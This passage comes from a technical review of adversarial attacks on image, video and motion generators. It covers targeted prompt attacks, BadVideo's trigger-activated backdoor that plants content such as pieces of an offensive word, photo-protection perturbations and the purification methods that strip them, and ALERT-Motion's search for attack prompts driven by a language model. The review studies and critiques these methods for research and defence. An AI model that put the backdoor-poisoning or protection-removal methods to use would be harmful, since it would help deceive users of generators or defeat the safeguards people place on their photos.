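*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, by Zhang, Wang and Liu, comes closer to the hijacking scenario because the attacker must keep part of an existing prompt. The attack generates ten reference images of the target, such as a pizza, and encodes them with CLIP. It then adjusts the prompt's token vectors to move its CLIP text vector toward those of the images, and rounds each adjusted token vector to the nearest permitted English token so that the result is a real prompt. Once the reference images exist, the search needs only CLIP's encoders.

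One version of the attack keeps the prompt's nouns and replaces the other words, including verbs, prepositions and adjectives. The other leaves the prompt intact and adds five words at the end. Neither may use the target's name or the ten words closest to it in a standard word-embedding model.

Zhang, Wang and Liu tested 100 prompts against ten target objects on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten images for each combination. Their main success rate rises with the number of images, so it appears to count a combination as a success if any of its ten images shows the target.

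| Prompt | At least one hit in ten images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| One word added | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Five words added | 35.1% | 17.9% |
| Words other than nouns replaced | 44.8% | 25.7% |

The hits in the last row are concentrated in fewer than half of the combinations. If every combination had the same 25.7% chance per image, about 95% of them would have produced at least one hit in ten images, but only 44.8% did. Among those that did, about 57% of the images showed the target (0.257 / 0.448). Changing the starting noise therefore seems to matter less here than whether the search found a good prompt for that target.

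Adding a single word, as T2VAttack's insertion attack does, gave the attacker almost no control. Even adding five words produced the target in fewer than one image in five.

The successful words also tend to describe the target. "Pepperoni" leads to pizza, "deere" to a tractor and "spitfire" to a warplane. Averaged over one to five added words, 66.9% of the combinations produced a hit when CLIP classified the attacked prompt as a description of the target, compared with 21.8% for all prompts. A reader who saw "pepperoni" at the end of a prompt might expect a pizza too. The study has no baseline that adds "pizza", so we can't tell from its success rates whether the attack misled the model or the model followed a hint.

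Zhang, Wang and Liu also tried to give an image a chosen style, such as watercolour, while keeping its subject, which was much harder than just changing the image. With a loss term that protects the subject, replacing words raised the share of images in the target style from 3.7% to only 10.6%. Without that term, the share rose to 30.1%, but the share of images that still showed the original subject dropped from 85.7% to 68.4%.

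They also reran RIATIG on the ten target objects under their own restrictions, and at most 4.6% of the combinations produced a hit in ten images. This doesn't contradict the original result of 45 successes in 50, because the original search could rewrite the whole sentence and misspell the target, while the rerun had to keep the nouns or the entire prompt and measured success differently.

### Some targets are much easier than others

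Shahgir and colleagues also attacked a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, using gradients to find suffixes for 100 hand-written pairs of prompts that differ in one noun. They ran the attack ten times per pair and generated five images per suffix. They counted a suffix as successful if at least three images matched the target prompt. The better of their two search methods succeeded 26.4% of the time.

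Success rates varied widely around the average. Turning a swan on a lake into a horse failed in all ten attempts, but turning the horse into a swan succeeded in nine of ten. Swapping a man and a woman reading in a library worked in 70% of attempts in one direction and 50% in the other, while swapping a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions. An attacker who can choose the target after some trial runs could therefore report almost any success rate.

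Their check of automatic judges is also useful for video. Three volunteers labelled 200 images, and the researchers compared several models' labels with the majority vote. InstructBLIP, which answers questions about pictures, agreed with people on 86% of hits and misses, while CLIP agreed on only 70%. Zhang, Wang and Liu used CLIP both to guide their search and to judge the results, so some of their hits may be CLIP errors that the search exploited.

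These results come from 2023 and early 2024, and a brief search of later preprints found no similar targeted test on a newer image generator. *CAHS-Attack*, from late 2025, builds its suffixes with a tree search, but it also targets Stable Diffusion. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) studies how to restore concepts that developers have removed from the image model Flux. It reports that attacks that succeed on Stable Diffusion often fail on Flux, and that optimising one prompt on Flux can take more than 20 minutes. Restoring removed concepts is a different task, but these findings are a reason not to assume that the older success rates still hold.

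### What T2VAttack can show about control

T2VAttack's semantic objective contains no target, so a low score isn't evidence that the attacker controlled what the video showed instead. If "microwave a dog running happily" produced a microwave, the added word would have determined the object, but the search kept that word because it damaged the video, not because the attacker had set a microwave as the target.

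The variant that favours a frozen copy of the original scene comes closer to letting an attacker choose what the video shows. Li and colleagues described the desired result in advance, and the attack removed most of the motion from ModelScope's videos while keeping much of the scene. But the target was the model's own video without movement, which is easier to achieve than replacing the subject, such as turning a panda into a horse.

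Their published videos could answer part of the question without a new attack. For every prompt where the added word names a visible object, someone could check whether the video shows that object, the original subject, both or neither. If many videos showed only the added object, that would suggest a single noun can replace the original subject. The sample would be biased because each video was the worst of 64, so the result would describe the attack's most successful cases, not added nouns in general.

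A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no targeted text attack on a text-to-video model, except in work on bypassing safety filters, which has a different goal. The search was narrow, so an unpublished or differently labelled test may exist. Long and colleagues can make a model behave as if its prompt didn't match, but they do it by altering the starting image.

ModelScope would be the easiest place to start. It builds on Stable Diffusion and uses the same size of CLIP encoder as version 2.1, so anyone could try Zhang, Wang and Liu's successful prompts on it and see whether the pizza appears. CogVideoX and Open-Sora would need a different search, because their T5 text encoder has no matching image encoder. An attacker could compare T5's vectors for the attacked and target prompts, as Shahgir and colleagues did with CLIP's, or generate videos and score them.

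### Choosing the content by tampering with training

*BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did get T2V models to show content the attacker chose in advance. The attack is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and switches on with a trigger in the prompt. In the paper's scenario, a user downloads a video model and pays an outside party to fine-tune it on the user's own data. That party alters some of the training videos and adds the trigger to their captions. The fine-tuned model works normally until a prompt contains the trigger.

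The attacker puts the chosen content in parts of the scene that the prompt leaves open. In one version, pieces of an offensive word appear in different frames. In another, a background object gradually turns into something else. In the third, the whole scene's mood darkens. All three spread the content over time, so a single frame can look harmless.

The experiments used LaVie, which has 3 billion parameters, and Open-Sora 1.2, which was also one of the four models tested in T2VAttack. Volunteers watched 100 randomly chosen videos to see whether the planted content appeared, and a multimodal language model judged whether each video still showed what the prompt described.

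| Model | Planted content present (people) | Prompted content kept | Prompted content kept after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 90.2–92.3% | 72.8–76.4% | 78.5% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 79.5–93.5% | 71.0–74.9% | 89.6% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the attack. Models fine-tuned on clean data never showed the planted content, so the judges weren't reporting it in every video. The backdoor removed little of the prompted scene on LaVie, but on Open-Sora the share of videos that kept the prompted content fell by about 15 to 19 percentage points.

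In the cafe example, this attack adds something to the scene rather than replacing it, and is meant to keep the panda. The person who types the trigger can't choose a new target, because each trigger produces the kind of content planted with it during training. However, Wang and colleagues put three backdoors with different triggers into one model and found only a slight loss of effectiveness.

Backdoors and adversarial prompts also require different access. A dishonest fine-tuning service can retrain the model to add a backdoor, while a malicious autocomplete plug-in can only change the prompt. Users can avoid the service's backdoor by getting the original weights from a trusted source, but an adversarial prompt, if one worked, would work on those weights too. *BadVideo* shows that Open-Sora can learn to add chosen content in response to a trigger. It doesn't show whether any wording could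 make the unmodified model do so.

### What a convincing test on video would need

Researchers have to fix the targets before the search begins. Shahgir and colleagues' rules for writing prompt pairs would suit video: the model must handle both prompts reliably, the prompts must differ by one noun, and the two scenes must look clearly different. Because success depended so much on direction, they should run every pair both ways, which makes 100 attacks for 50 pairs.

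The test shouldn't reuse the starting noise from the search. Once the attacker has settled on a prompt, the test should generate videos with new seeds, for example ten, and include every video in the result. An attack might count as successful if at least six of the ten show the target without the original subject.

A judge that was not used in the search should check each video separately for the panda and for the horse. These two checks distinguish departure, addition and replacement, whereas Shahgir and colleagues' middle category combines the first two. People should review a sample of the results. Objects are a better starting point than actions because automatic scorers are worse at recognising events.

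The attacked prompt should also be compared with simpler prompts on the same ten seeds. The unchanged prompt shows how often a horse appears by chance, and the plain target prompt shows how well the model can draw the scene. Adding a random word to the unchanged prompt controls for the effect of extra text. The most important baseline adds the target word, as in "horse a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris".

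If that crude edit produces a horse and no panda in 40% of videos and the optimised prompt does so in 35%, the attacker has gained nothing from the optimisation except perhaps a less obvious prompt. Testers could check this by showing people the optimised prompt and asking what they expect to see. If they answer "a horse", the model has only generated what the prompt appears to describe. A 35% success rate with a prompt that makes readers expect a panda would be strong evidence of control.

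Such a test is feasible on a small model. A 64-query search for each of 100 attacks requires 6,400 videos. The 100 plain prompts serve as both originals and targets, so they need 1,000 videos, and the other three conditions need 3,000. The total is 10,400 videos, about as many as T2VAttack's insertion attack needed per model. At CogVideoX's 49 seconds per clip, generating them would take about six days on one data-centre GPU.

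## Can a changed image override the text prompt?

A changed image can ruin a video even when the prompt fits the picture. In most published tests, the subject stays recognisable while its shape and movement become incoherent, and the scores for matching the prompt hardly drop. The tests therefore don't establish that the changed image overrides the prompt.

Most of this work is on immunization, so the "attacker" is usually a photo's owner trying to stop strangers from animating it.

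### How a picture can change the effect of a word

Inside the denoiser, attention scores each pair of a video location and a word as $s=q\cdot k/\sqrt d$, where $q$ is the location's query vector, $k$ is the word's key vector, and $d$ is their dimension. In CogVideoX, the image is part of the denoiser's input, so $q$ depends on it. If a perturbation to the image shifts $q$ by $\Delta q$, the score shifts by $\Delta q\cdot k/\sqrt d$, and a word such as "drinking" can lose influence even if the prompt is unchanged.

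Wan adds text attention and image attention together, so an attacker can also alter the image to partly cancel the text. For the same reason, a clear prompt can outweigh a damaged image.

### Why a simple perturbation wears off

Long and colleagues first adapted PhotoGuard to Wan 2.1. PhotoGuard is an older method that protects photographs from AI editing by changing the picture so that the autoencoder produces the latent of a different image. The adapted attack spoiled the start of the video, but the later frames recovered.

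One of the two reasons they give is the autoencoder. Only the first frame of Wan's dummy video contains the photo. The encoder is causal, so each slice of the latent depends only on current and earlier frames, and the first frame's influence fades quickly from slice to slice. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, saw something similar when they perturbed every frame of a real video separately. After a pass through the autoencoder, the early frames were badly damaged, but the later ones gradually returned to normal.

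The other reason, Long and colleagues conclude, is that the prompt repairs the damage from a perturbed photo during denoising. At each denoising step, they estimated the finished picture from the latent of a swan photo and measured how far it was from the estimate in an ordinary run, which used the original photo and a fitting prompt. When they paired the original photo with a prompt about a dragon, the distance grew steadily (a slope of +0.0039), and the video resembled neither a swan nor a dragon. When they used the fitting prompt with a photo perturbed to attack only the autoencoder, the distance shrank (−0.0100).

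That conclusion may overstate the text's role. A perturbation aimed at the autoencoder leaves the image vectors on Wan's other route largely intact, and these also encode a swan, so the recovery could come from them as much as from the words. Running the same perturbed photo with an empty prompt would help separate the two, although it would also switch off guidance.

### Immune2V: imitating the wrong prompt

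Immune2V, the method that Long and colleagues built on these findings, has one loss for each problem. Against the fading, they replace the target. Instead of a target image followed by blank frames, they repeat the target image in every frame and encode the result, so that each slice of the latent has something definite to move toward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}}=\sum_{s}\big\lVert z_s(I+\delta)-z_s^{\text{target}}\big\rVert_2$$

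Here $I$ is the photo, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $z_s$ is slice $s$ of the latent. The altered photo still occupies only the first frame, so it can change later slices only through what the encoder carries forward from that frame. The paper plots a "deviation" that stays high across all slices under this loss, but defines it as the gap between the target's latent and the clean one. The plot therefore shows how far each slice would have to move to reach the target, not how far it moved.

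The attack counters the prompt's repairing effect by building on the dragon result, where a mismatched prompt was enough to wreck the video. It searches for a photo that has the same effect on the model when the prompt is normal.

1. They run the denoiser on the original photo with a mismatched prompt, such as one about a massive firework, and store the noisy latent at each of the 25 steps.
2. In every round of optimisation they pick one stored latent $x_t$ from the ten noisiest steps, because the layout of the video forms early.
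3. They pass $x_t$ through the first three blocks of the network twice, once with the original photo and the mismatched prompt, and once with the perturbed photo and a fitting prompt.
4. They adjust the perturbation to bring the two sets of internal features closer together.

In symbols, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}=\mathbb{E}_t\sum_{s}\big\lVert h_s(x_t,I,c_{\text{bad}})-h_s(x_t,I+\delta,c_{\text{good}})\big\rVert_2$$

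where $h_s$ stands for the features of slice $s$ after the third block, and $c_{\text{bad}}$ and $c_{\text{good}}$ are the embeddings of the mismatched and the fitting prompt. The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}}+0.125\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}$. Projected gradient descent minimises it over 500 rounds, with no colour value allowed to change by more than 32/255. That takes about 25 minutes per photo on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

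In the swan analysis, the finished method flattened the slope from −0.0100 to −0.0069, so the fitting prompt still pulled the video back toward normal, but more slowly.

### How much did the imitation contribute?

The main test used 50 photos, mostly first frames from a video dataset, and 17-frame clips generated by the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. GPT-4o-mini wrote one fitting and one mismatched prompt per photo. Lower scores mean more damage.

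| Photo given to Wan 2.1 | Similarity to the photo | Match with the prompt | Subject consistency | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 30.55 | 95.9 | 5.24 |
| Random noise, same budget | 81.2 | 30.28 | 95.5 | 5.27 |
| PhotoGuard, autoencoder version | 73.4 | 29.92 | 93.6 | 4.78 |
| Immune2V | 73.6 | 29.84 | 91.7 | 4.35 |
| Immune2V, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}}$ only | 75.9 | 29.74 | 92.1 | 4.87 |
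| Immune2V, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}$ only | 82.3 | 29.95 | 93.7 | 5.02 |

Immune2V disrupts the subject more than PhotoGuard does, but most of its effect comes from the autoencoder loss. Adding the imitation of a wrong prompt lowered subject consistency by only another 0.4 points and slightly improved the match with the real prompt. If the perturbed photo acted like a prompt about fireworks, the match with the real prompt should have fallen most. It fell by 0.7 points out of 30.55, and random noise accounts for 0.3 of that drop.

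The prompt score is a weak measure here, though. It averages the CLIP similarity between the prompt and each frame, and the prompt names the object in the photo, so a frame showing a motionless or distorted swan still matches "a black swan swimming in the river" fairly well.

Long and colleagues report no human ratings. They had the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of videos for 30 of the photos and choose the worse one. It judged Immune2V's video worse at matching the prompt than the video from the original photo in 87% of cases. Against PhotoGuard's autoencoder version, the figure was 53% (16 of 30), which is no better than chance. On smoothness of motion, it was 70%. They also compared Immune2V with a version of PhotoGuard that works through the whole denoising process, but memory limits meant they could only optimise that version on a single frame with ten steps, so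 it wasn't a strong baseline.

Gemini's comparisons of first frames raise doubts about whether Immune2V's changes are hard to see. According to the paper, the percentages show how often Immune2V's frame looked more distorted. It would then never have looked worse than the unaltered photo's frame, but would have looked worse than PhotoGuard's in 73% of cases, which contradicts the paper's statement that PhotoGuard distorts the picture more. The percentages fit that statement only if they count how often Immune2V's frame looked *better*. If so, Gemini judged the protected frame more distorted than the original in all 30 cases.

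A budget of 32/255 is large, about an eighth of the range from darkest to brightest. With 8/255, the videos stayed nearly as close to the photo as without protection (84.4 against 85.0), though subject consistency dropped to 93.2. Long and colleagues called the two smaller budgets they tried insufficient and rejected 64/255 because it left noticeable marks on the photo.

### Anti-Prompt: weakening the text

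In *Anti-Prompt*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when they left the prompt empty, CogVideoX, LTX-Video (a fast open model from the company Lightricks) and Wan produced videos in which the subject deformed and the scene lost its structure. The prompt seems to keep the video coherent as well as specify what should happen in it, so they try to make the model behave as if the prompt were missing.

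The videos may collapse with an empty prompt because guidance is off, rather than because the text is missing. If the sampler keeps the image in both predictions used by classifier-free guidance, an empty prompt makes them identical, so the guidance scale $w$ has no effect. Keeping the prompt and setting $w=1$, which also turns guidance off, would show which explanation is right. Either one is compatible with protecting an image by altering it, because an image that weakens the text's influence also shrinks the difference that guidance amplifies.

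The method minimises three terms together:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ suppresses the text. In CogVideoX, where text and video share one attention sequence, this term is the average score $s$ between video locations and words, summed over layers. In LTX-Video, where the text enters through separate cross-attention, it is the squared size of what that cross-attention adds to the video.

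The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$ strengthens the visual signals. In CogVideoX, it is minus the average score between video locations and other video or image elements, so minimising it raises those scores. In LTX-Video, it does the same for the output of self-attention, which contains no text. Song and colleagues added it because suppression alone depends on the words used during optimisation and might fail with a new prompt.

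The two work together in CogVideoX. Suppose a location can attend to one word with score 0 and one image element with score 1. The softmax gives the word $e^0/(e^0+e^1)=27\%$ of the attention. If the perturbation lowers the word's score to −1 and raises the image element's to 2, the word's share falls to 5%. The result is less certain in the real model, because the loss uses average scores while the softmax gives the most weight to the highest ones. The average over all words can drop without lowering the score of the one word that matters.

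Finally, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}$ is the squared distance between the picture's latent and that of a black image. Minimizing it means the model also gets less information from the picture. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1 for CogVideoX, and 0.1 and 0.01 for LTX-Video, where the loss terms have different scales.

The search takes only 50 gradient steps, spread over five passes through ten denoising steps, and doesn't require generating a finished video. On a data-centre GPU, it takes about 7 minutes per photo for CogVideoX and 1.5 minutes for LTX-Video.

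### Results on CogVideoX and LTX-Video

Song and colleagues protected 355 photos from VBench's image-to-video set. Their baseline was I2VGuard, a 2025 method that attacks the consistency between frames. Its code isn't public, so they rebuilt it from the published description and gave it the same limit on pixel changes as their own method.

They scored the videos with VBench and with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that received four frames per second, listed any faults, then scored each video from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the subject remains present, whether its shape holds, whether the motion is coherent and how free the picture is of artefacts. The table gives the average of these four scores, first with the prompts used during optimisation and then with new, livelier prompts written by GPT-4.

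| Model | Photo | Average mark | With new prompts | VBench subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | Original | 4.58 | 4.38 | 95.1 |
| CogVideoX | I2VGuard | 3.92 | 3.86 | 93.3 |
| CogVideoX | Anti-Prompt, optimised with empty prompts | 3.52 | not reported | 89.6 |
| CogVideoX | Anti-Prompt | 3.25 | 2.99 | 87.5 |
| LTX-Video | Original | 4.13 | 3.13 | 95.1 |
| LTX-Video | I2VGuard | 3.28 | 2.46 | 90.3 |
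| LTX-Video | Anti-Prompt, optimised with empty prompts | 3.23 | not reported | 89.5 |
| LTX-Video | Anti-Prompt | 3.12 | 2.38 | 89.4 |

Anti-Prompt outperforms the rebuilt I2VGuard clearly on CogVideoX and narrowly on LTX-Video. Song and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the softmax, which can turn a modest change in scores into a large change in attention shares.

The protection also works with unseen prompts, though the result on LTX-Video is harder to interpret. The livelier prompts lowered the score for *unprotected* photos to 3.13, about the same as for protected photos with the ordinary prompts. LTX-Video makes poor videos from demanding prompts anyway, so the perturbation isn't always the cause of a bad clip from a protected photo.

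Optimising with empty prompts kept about 80% of the drop on CogVideoX and 89% on LTX-Video, so a photo's owner could run the method without guessing any prompt. This also suggests that the perturbation doesn't learn to block particular meanings, since an empty prompt has no words to suppress. It must act on something more general, such as the balance between visual attention and whatever occupies the text positions.

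The tests of separate terms on CogVideoX are consistent with that. The encoder term alone gave an average mark of 4.11. Adding text suppression lowered it to 3.92, adding the visual term instead lowered it to 3.59, and using all three lowered it to 3.25. Text suppression, which gives the method its name, therefore had less effect than amplifying visual attention when each was added separately, though it lowered the mark more when the visual term was also present. Song and colleagues don't report how much the text's share of attention fell, which would have been the most direct check.

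Anti-Prompt, unlike Immune2V, was tested with human raters. Thirty people from the computer vision community each saw 20 sets of three videos, made from the original photo, the I2VGuard version and the Anti-Prompt version, without knowing which was which. They chose Anti-Prompt's video as the worst in 79.1% of cases, I2VGuard's in 10.9% and the original's in 10.0%. The sets were weighted toward lively scenes and human activities, where the method works best. In calm scenes the video stays close to the photo, with little motion for the perturbation to disrupt.

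### Attacks on image features and motion

Other methods change the image to damage the video without targeting the prompt's influence. Song and colleagues describe I2VGuard as generating a target video and making the attention within the video less consistent over time. Long and colleagues note that it clearly helped only on Stable Video Diffusion, an older model, and gained little on CogVideoX, which I2VGuard's developers attribute to modern video autoencoders. Vid-Freeze, also from 2025, suppresses attention weights to try to freeze the video.

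*Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen et al., 2026) attacks the features that represent the person in the photo. Recognisable structure appears in the late layers of a video transformer, while the early layers hold little meaning. One loss forces the features of the last three layers to resemble those of the network's third layer, so that the structure never forms. Another loss pulls the features toward those of an unrelated image.

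Most methods alter an image's red, green and blue values. Anti-I2V instead shifts colour while leaving brightness alone, then adjusts the image's coarse, low-frequency patterns, all within 16/255 per colour value. In tests on 1,000 people's faces, it lowered the average similarity between the generated face and the real one from 0.721 to 0.448 on CogVideoX, while the best older method lowered it to 0.554. On DynamiCrafter, an older model, Anti-I2V lowered similarity from 0.528 to 0.151. The effect remained about as strong when three new prompts per photo replaced the usual one. But an average similarity of 0.448 doesn't measure how many viewers would still recognise the person.

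*I2VShield* (Guo, Qu and Lu, 2026) comes closer to attacking the prompt, because it targets the cross-attention features, where image and text meet. It trains a small network to take a photo and a prompt and produce, in a single pass, a perturbation that pushes these features as far as possible from their normal values. Protecting a photo against CogVideoX takes 2.2 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 1,438 trillion for PhotoGuard. The network needs a prompt, which the photo's owner doesn't have, but this seems to matter little because a version without the prompt did almost as much damage.

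| Method | What the perturbation changes | Pixel limit |
|---|---|---|
| Immune2V | Latent of the photo, and early features to match a wrong prompt | 32/255 |
| Anti-Prompt | Balance between text and visual attention, and latent of the photo | 8/255 |
| Anti-I2V | Features of the person in late layers | 16/255 |
| I2VShield | Cross-attention features, in any direction | No figure given |

We can't tell from these studies which method is strongest, because their limits differ by a factor of four and they use different models, photos and scores.

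### Another scene, a disregarded prompt or a broken video?

Overriding the prompt could mean that the video shows a different scene, keeps the photo's subject but ignores the requested action, or breaks down. The difference is important for understanding how text conditioning fails, though a photo's owner may not care, since any of these outcomes spoils a fake.

In these results, the attacks rarely produce a different scene. On CogVideoX, Anti-Prompt lowered the score for keeping the subject only from 4.86 to 4.37, while the scores fell by 1.3 points for shape, 1.3 for motion and 2.3 for freedom from artefacts. Guo and colleagues show examples in which CogVideoX drifts toward unrelated content, but on Wan the faces distort and change colour, and on Open-Sora they mostly stop moving. None of the methods lets the owner choose a replacement scene. Immune2V comes closest because it uses a firework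 prompt, but it aims to reproduce the disruption that a mismatched prompt causes, not to generate a video of fireworks.

There is also little evidence that a changed image makes the model ignore the prompt. Guo and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate how well each video followed its prompt, and the unprotected videos already scored near the top of the scale. With protection, the rating fell from 4.94 to 4.87 on CogVideoX and from 4.88 to 4.85 on Open-Sora, but rose from 4.86 to 4.93 on Wan. Yet the protection reduced general visual quality most on Wan, from 0.52 to 0.43. An attack can disrupt how a model combines image and text and still leave a video that follows the prompt. Gemini's ratings may also have been too generous, and 100 test photos are too few to read much into differences of a few hundredths.

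A broken video is therefore the best description of the usual outcome. Weakened text guidance could still be a cause, since the empty-prompt videos suggest that a model might collapse this way when it loses that guidance.

Researchers could test the cause more directly by comparing how strongly the prompt moves the denoiser's prediction with the protected photo and with the original:

$$R=\frac{\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,I+\delta)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,I+\delta)\big\rVert}{\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,I)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,I)\big\rVert}$$

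If $R$ is 0.3, the altered photo has reduced the prompt's pull by 70% at that step. If $R$ stays near 1 while the video degrades, the alteration is damaging the video in some other way. Measuring $R$ takes a few denoising steps and doesn't require finishing a video. If $R$ were 0.5, a stranger could double the guidance scale from 6 to 12 and restore the pull to its original size, at least for that step. No one seems to have tried this against Anti-Prompt.

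One could also check finished videos by animating a protected photo of a dog with "the dog sits down" and with "the dog runs away", from the same starting noise. If the photo has overridden the text, the two videos should be much more alike than two made from the original photo with the same prompts. If they still differ in the expected way, the model is following its prompt, but badly.

### Does the protection carry over to other models?

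All of these methods need a model's weights, but a stranger may use a different model. Vu et al. and Song et al. therefore each made perturbations on one model and tested them on another. Lower numbers mean stronger protection.

| Method and score | Made on | Tested on | Original photo | Protected photo | Made and tested on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Prompt, average mark | CogVideoX | LTX-Video | 4.13 | 3.25 | 3.12 |
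| Anti-Prompt, average mark | LTX-Video | CogVideoX | 4.58 | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| Anti-I2V, face similarity | CogVideoX | Open-Sora 1.2 | 0.598 | 0.467 | 0.461 |
| Anti-I2V, face similarity | CogVideoX | DynamiCrafter | 0.528 | 0.294 | 0.151 |
| Anti-I2V, face similarity | CogVideoX | Wan 2.2 | 0.672 | 0.439 | not reported |

Perturbations made on CogVideoX also work well on other models. Anti-Prompt kept 87% of its effect on LTX-Video, and Anti-I2V lost almost none of its effect on Open-Sora. Vu and colleagues appear to have run the transfer tests on a subset of 200 people, so the last column is only a rough comparison for their method. They also had to resize the protected photos to fit each model, so the perturbations survived at least that much resizing.

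Transfer in the reverse direction, from LTX-Video to CogVideoX, was much weaker, with Anti-Prompt keeping about a third of its effect. About 70% of the remaining effect came from the artefact score, and the subject was as well preserved as in videos from the original photo (4.84 against 4.86). This is poor protection, since a stranger would still get a usable animation with some visual noise. Song and colleagues describe the transfer as effective, and it does beat I2VGuard, which achieved almost nothing in that direction.

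It might be better to optimise on the larger or more robust model, but two models are too few to establish that, and CogVideoX differs from LTX-Video in attention design as well as size.

Immune2V easily damaged example videos from two older models, DynamiCrafter and I2VGen-XL, which Long and colleagues attribute to older autoencoders and smaller training sets. But they ran the method on those models directly, so the examples don't show that a perturbation made on Wan would work on them. Guo and colleagues train a separate network for each target model. None of the four studies reports a test on a commercial video service, which a stranger with no technical skill would most likely use.

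### Compression, resizing and purification

A photo's protection has to survive ordinary handling, because websites compress and resize uploads. Someone may also deliberately try to remove the adversarial patterns, which is called purification. Song and colleagues tested Anti-Prompt against both. They cropped photos to 80% of their width and height and scaled them back up, saved them as JPEG files at quality 60, or ran them through ADVClean, a program that strips adversarial noise.

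| Treatment of the protected photo | Average mark on CogVideoX | Average mark on LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| Crop and resize | 4.05 | 3.08 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 4.01 | 2.80 |
| ADVClean | 4.00 | 3.62 |
| Unprotected and untreated photo, for comparison | 4.58 | 4.13 |

On CogVideoX, cropping and JPEG compression each removed more than half of the protection and most of the lead over I2VGuard, which scored 4.06 after cropping and 4.03 after JPEG compression.

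Even the remaining effect may be smaller than it looks, because the tables don't include scores for unprotected photos that went through the same treatments. Compression blurs a picture and can make a video worse by itself, as probably happened on LTX-Video, where JPEG compression lowered the score from 3.12 to 2.80. Compression is unlikely to have strengthened the perturbation, so some of that drop should appear with unprotected photos too.

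Song and colleagues reply that their settings were severe and that readers should judge the losses accordingly. This is a fair point about ordinary uploads, but it doesn't help against someone who wants to remove the protection, because they can choose the settings and need only a picture that still looks good enough to animate. Song and colleagues accept purification as a limitation and suggest borrowing from image-editing defences that account for it during optimisation.

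Anti-I2V seems more durable. On CogVideoX, JPEG compression at a setting of 40% raised the similarity to the real face only from 0.46 to 0.47. Vu and colleagues credit the use of colour and coarse patterns, which compression tends to preserve. Their own comparison supports this only in part, because a version with the same losses but ordinary red, green and blue changes was almost as durable, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.57. The colour and frequency design improved the initial protection more than its durability.

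Purification with a diffusion model gave mixed results. These methods add noise to the photo and then use an image model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. GrIDPure raised the videos' quality score from 0.56 to 0.68, recovering about half of the quality lost to the protection, but raised face similarity only from 0.46 to 0.49. DiffPure lowered face similarity to 0.33, probably because it altered the face while cleaning the photo. That would make it unsuitable for creating a convincing fake of a particular person. Purifying the unprotected photos as well would test this explanation.

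Immune2V and I2VShield have no published results on compression or purification. Immune2V's larger perturbation budget might help its protection survive either one, but it also makes the marks on the photo easier to see.

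## How do these attacks compare with those on other generative models?

Someone attacking a video model through its prompt can change only whole words or characters, and each trial requires generating a complete video and returns only one score. Attacks on most other generative models avoid at least one of these limits, usually because the attacker changes pixels or control signals and can follow a gradient. Their success rates can't be applied to video prompts because each study defines success differently, but their search methods show what makes an attack easy or hard.

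### A language model that searches for prompts

Text-to-motion models take a sentence such as "a person swam in free style" and generate the movement of a human body, which animators can apply to a character. They output joint positions and velocities rather than pixels, but two leading models, MDM and MLD, are diffusion models like those for video.

Miao, Ma and colleagues, in *Autonomous LLM-Enhanced Adversarial Attack for Text-to-Motion*, introduced an attack on them called ALERT-Motion in 2025. The attacker picks a movement and looks for a prompt that produces it without describing it in similar words:

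$$\max_{p}\ s_m\big(G(p),\,m^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_p(p,\,p^{*})<0.4$$

Here $G$ is the motion model, $m^{*}$ the target movement and $p^{*}$ its plain description. The function $s_m$ compares two movements using TMR, an encoder that matches movements with texts, and $s_p$ compares two sentences. As with RIATIG on image generators, the prompt must differ from the target's description rather than stay close to a user's request.

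RIATIG changes words and letters by fixed rules, whereas ALERT-Motion leaves the rewriting to a language model, GPT-3.5:

1. The language model receives one random description of a movement and writes variations on it.
2. A second instruction has it rewrite these as fluent sentences about motion.
3. The attack generates a movement from each sentence and measures its similarity to the target.
4. The language model receives the sentences with their scores and combines parts of them into new ones, which go back to step 2.

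The search runs for 50 rounds of 20 prompts each. In the published pseudocode, only every other round generates movements, which implies about 500 movements per target, though the paper gives no total. The same loop would work on a video model if a video scorer replaced TMR, but generating 500 clips would take about seven hours even on the smaller CogVideoX.

The experiment used 20 target movements and two older methods for comparison, RIATIG and MacPromp, which splices together translations of the target's description. For each result, a separate evaluation model ranked the true description of the target against 19 wrong ones. The table shows how often the true one came first or in the top three. Random guessing would put it first about once and in the top three about three times.

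| Prompt | MLD: first | MLD: top three | MDM: first | MDM: top three | Perplexity on MLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 8 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 391 |
| MacPromp | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 3,061 |
| RIATIG | 4 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 1,102 |
| ALERT-Motion | 6 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 113 |

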